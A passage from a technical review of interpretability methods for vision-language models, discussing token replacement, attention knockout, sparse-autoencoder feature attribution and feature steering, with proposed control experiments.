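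The stable relation answers have other possible explanations. Each of these runs replaced only one object, and the position of the other may be enough to infer the relation. In a photograph of two things side by side, a mug near the left edge probably has the other object to its right. The block of identical average tokens could also mark where the missing object stood. Replacing both objects and adding a few decoy blocks elsewhere would test these explanations.

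The result also depends mainly on Qwen2.5-VL. Before any change, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 chose the right relation in 24.8% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing among four options, and the larger one reached only 40.2%.

Liu and colleagues trained linear classifiers at each layer to predict each image token's row and column. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5, layer 12 in the larger one and layer 10 in Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen's relation answers, read with the logit lens, stayed near chance in the early layers and improved sharply only after layer 19, well after position was readable. But position was also readable in the smaller LLaVA-1.5, which still answered at chance, so decoding information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

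Attention knockout is a more direct test of whether the model uses the object's tokens. Liu and colleagues stopped all tokens after the image from attending to them. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking this attention in layers 16 to 23 hurt the boxes most, while relation answers also suffered when it was blocked in several earlier groups of layers. Blocking it in every layer harmed both tasks more than blocking attention to random tokens did. This shows that relation answers depend on the object's tokens, although replacing those tokens with average ones had hardly mattered. One possible reason is that average tokens still mark the object's place, which blocked tokens can't do.

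### From encoder features to words

Token replacement says which region matters, but not which feature. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, describe an interactive tool for finding the encoder features behind a particular word in an answer. Some of these researchers also built PatchSAE, and they train similar SAEs on the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each word, they weight a feature's value h at each patch p by the attention a from the word to that patch:

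$$\mathrm{score}_k = \sum_p a_p\, h_{p,k}$$

A feature with the value 9 on a wall patch that gets 1% of the attention scores 0.09. A feature with the value 3 on a cat patch that gets 30% scores 0.9, so it moves ahead. The tool takes the 20 highest-scoring features for each word and groups those that follow a similar pattern across the words. The user can then zero a whole group, since a concept can persist through a related feature when only one is zeroed.

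In one example, the model's description of an underwater scene had four topics, and the tool found a matching group for each. Zeroing each group removed its topic from the description and left the others in place. This selectivity is good evidence that the groups affected the words they matched.

Lim and colleagues also present three failures of the model:

- In a photograph of a cup on a gloved hand, the model said the cup was on a surface, although glove features were active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten".
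- Asked whether an elderly person with a walker was sitting or standing, the model said "sitting". Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and zeroing them in two rounds changed the answer to "standing".
- The model described an optical illusion as a duck, although rabbit features were active too. Zeroing the duck features and strengthening the rabbit ones made it describe a rabbit.

The mitten case changes the question instead of a feature, and the new wording may suggest the answer. Asking the reworded question about a cup on a table, with a mitten nearby, would show whether it does. The walker case has only two possible answers, so almost any disturbance might have flipped the model's answer. Zeroing equally active features unrelated to posture would be a suitable control. The illusion is harder to interpret because two changes happened at once, and strong enough rabbit features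 might produce a rabbit in any picture.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, removed the picture altogether. They gave Gemma 3 and InternVL3 a plain white image, added one feature's direction w to the encoder's vector at every position,

$$x_p \leftarrow x_p + \alpha w$$

and asked the model to describe what the image highlighted. They chose the strength α on 500 other features. The answer then served as the feature's label.

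To check the labels, they had an image generator draw each one and measured how strongly the feature fired on the drawings. AUROC is the chance that the feature is more active on a drawing than on a random photograph, so 0.5 means no connection between the label and the feature. They also computed the usual IoU on ImageNet photographs. The table covers 1,000 features of Gemma 3's encoder.

| Source of the label | IoU | AUROC | Activation on drawings |
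|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 |
| Five most activating images | 0.206 | 0.740 | 0.365 |
| Both together | 0.209 | 0.806 | 0.518 |
| Steering with a random direction | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 |

A random direction gives a label unrelated to the feature, yet that label's IoU is almost three quarters of the real label's. The drawings separate the two labels far better. Ferrando and colleagues also report that the largest Gemma 3 described a bird in flight when shown the white image with no feature added. Someone who steered one feature and read "bird" could easily have concluded that the feature represented birds.

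Steering has a clear advantage for background features. Ferrando and colleagues looked at features where steering produced a much better IoU than the activating images did. Many of the steering labels described backgrounds, and for 125 of those features in each model, labels made from heatmaps named an animal instead. Because they chose features with large IoU differences, the count doesn't show how common the error is.

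This method changes the feature at every position of an empty image, so it shows what the feature can make the model output, but not whether the output depends on where the feature is. A simple extension would be to add the feature to only the top left quarter and ask the model where the object is.

Zhang and colleagues had less success with a white image. They steered 100 object features inside LLaVA-NeXT's language model, and the output changed for only 11. They note that results depend heavily on the prompt and that other features may suppress the one being tested. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no effect.

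### Controls for an intervention

Zhang and colleagues pass the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer in place of the original vector, so the reconstruction error enters the model along with any change to the feature. The baseline should therefore use the unchanged reconstruction. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 with the original vector, 2.5 with the unchanged reconstruction, and 2.3 with the feature zeroed. The effect of zeroing the feature is −0.2, but a comparison with the original run would give −1.7. Alternatively, the researcher can subtract only the feature's contribution from the original vector, which adds no reconstruction error.

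Their method also zeroes the feature before TopK selects the active ones, so the next strongest feature becomes active instead. In the earlier sofa example, zeroing "sofa" on the first patch would switch on "woven fabric". If the two features have nearly parallel directions, the answer might not change even though the model depends on what they share. Keeping the other active features fixed prevents this substitution.

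Information about an object can survive in the tokens around it, which is probably why Neo and colleagues impaired the model's answers more when they also replaced adjacent tokens. A researcher can widen the edited region by one ring of tokens at a time and compare each effect with that of editing an equally large block elsewhere in the image. If the effect keeps growing faster than it does for the control block, the added rings hold information the model uses. That information could be copied from the object or could be real context, such as the table under a cup. Changing the image's background around the object before running the model would help to tell these apart.

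Replacing tokens with zeros or an average token can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the missing object. Inserting activations from another image can also cause problems. Schaumlöffel and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both took the output of single attention heads from a run on the original photograph and inserted it into a run on a version with the object painted out. Some heads made the answer worse. When Liu and colleagues switched off such heads in normal runs, accuracy fell, which suggests that the heads were harmful only when their output came from a different image. The best control is to repeat the experiment with several replacements, such as an average token, tokens from the painted-out photograph and tokens from an unrelated one, and to trust the effects that appear with all of them.

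Steering a feature strongly enough can make a model output almost anything. Zhang and colleagues set a feature for eating to 50 and got a story about greed, but this means little unless we know how high the feature goes on ordinary inputs. VISTA's steering has the same problem because it uses a fixed strength of 10. Researchers should record the feature's normal range, increase the value in steps from there, and plot the answer at each step. Steering along random directions of the same length shows how much of the change any push of that size would cause. Asking about other parts of the image shows whether the effect stays in one region or the model repeats the same word regardless of the question.

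A high attention weight means that a token counted heavily in one attention head's output, but later layers may ignore that output. VisualScratchpad averages attention over all layers and heads. In LLaVA-1.5, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that only a small number of heads, mostly in layers 11 to 16, had a measurable effect on naming or finding objects. If LLaVA-NeXT is similar, most of the average comes from heads that don't matter for these tasks. Lim and colleagues rightly follow their attention scores with ablations. To tie the effect to a region, the researcher should zero the feature only on patches with high attention, then compare the result with zeroing it only on patches where it is equally active but attention is low. A larger change in the first case would show that attention had identified the right region.
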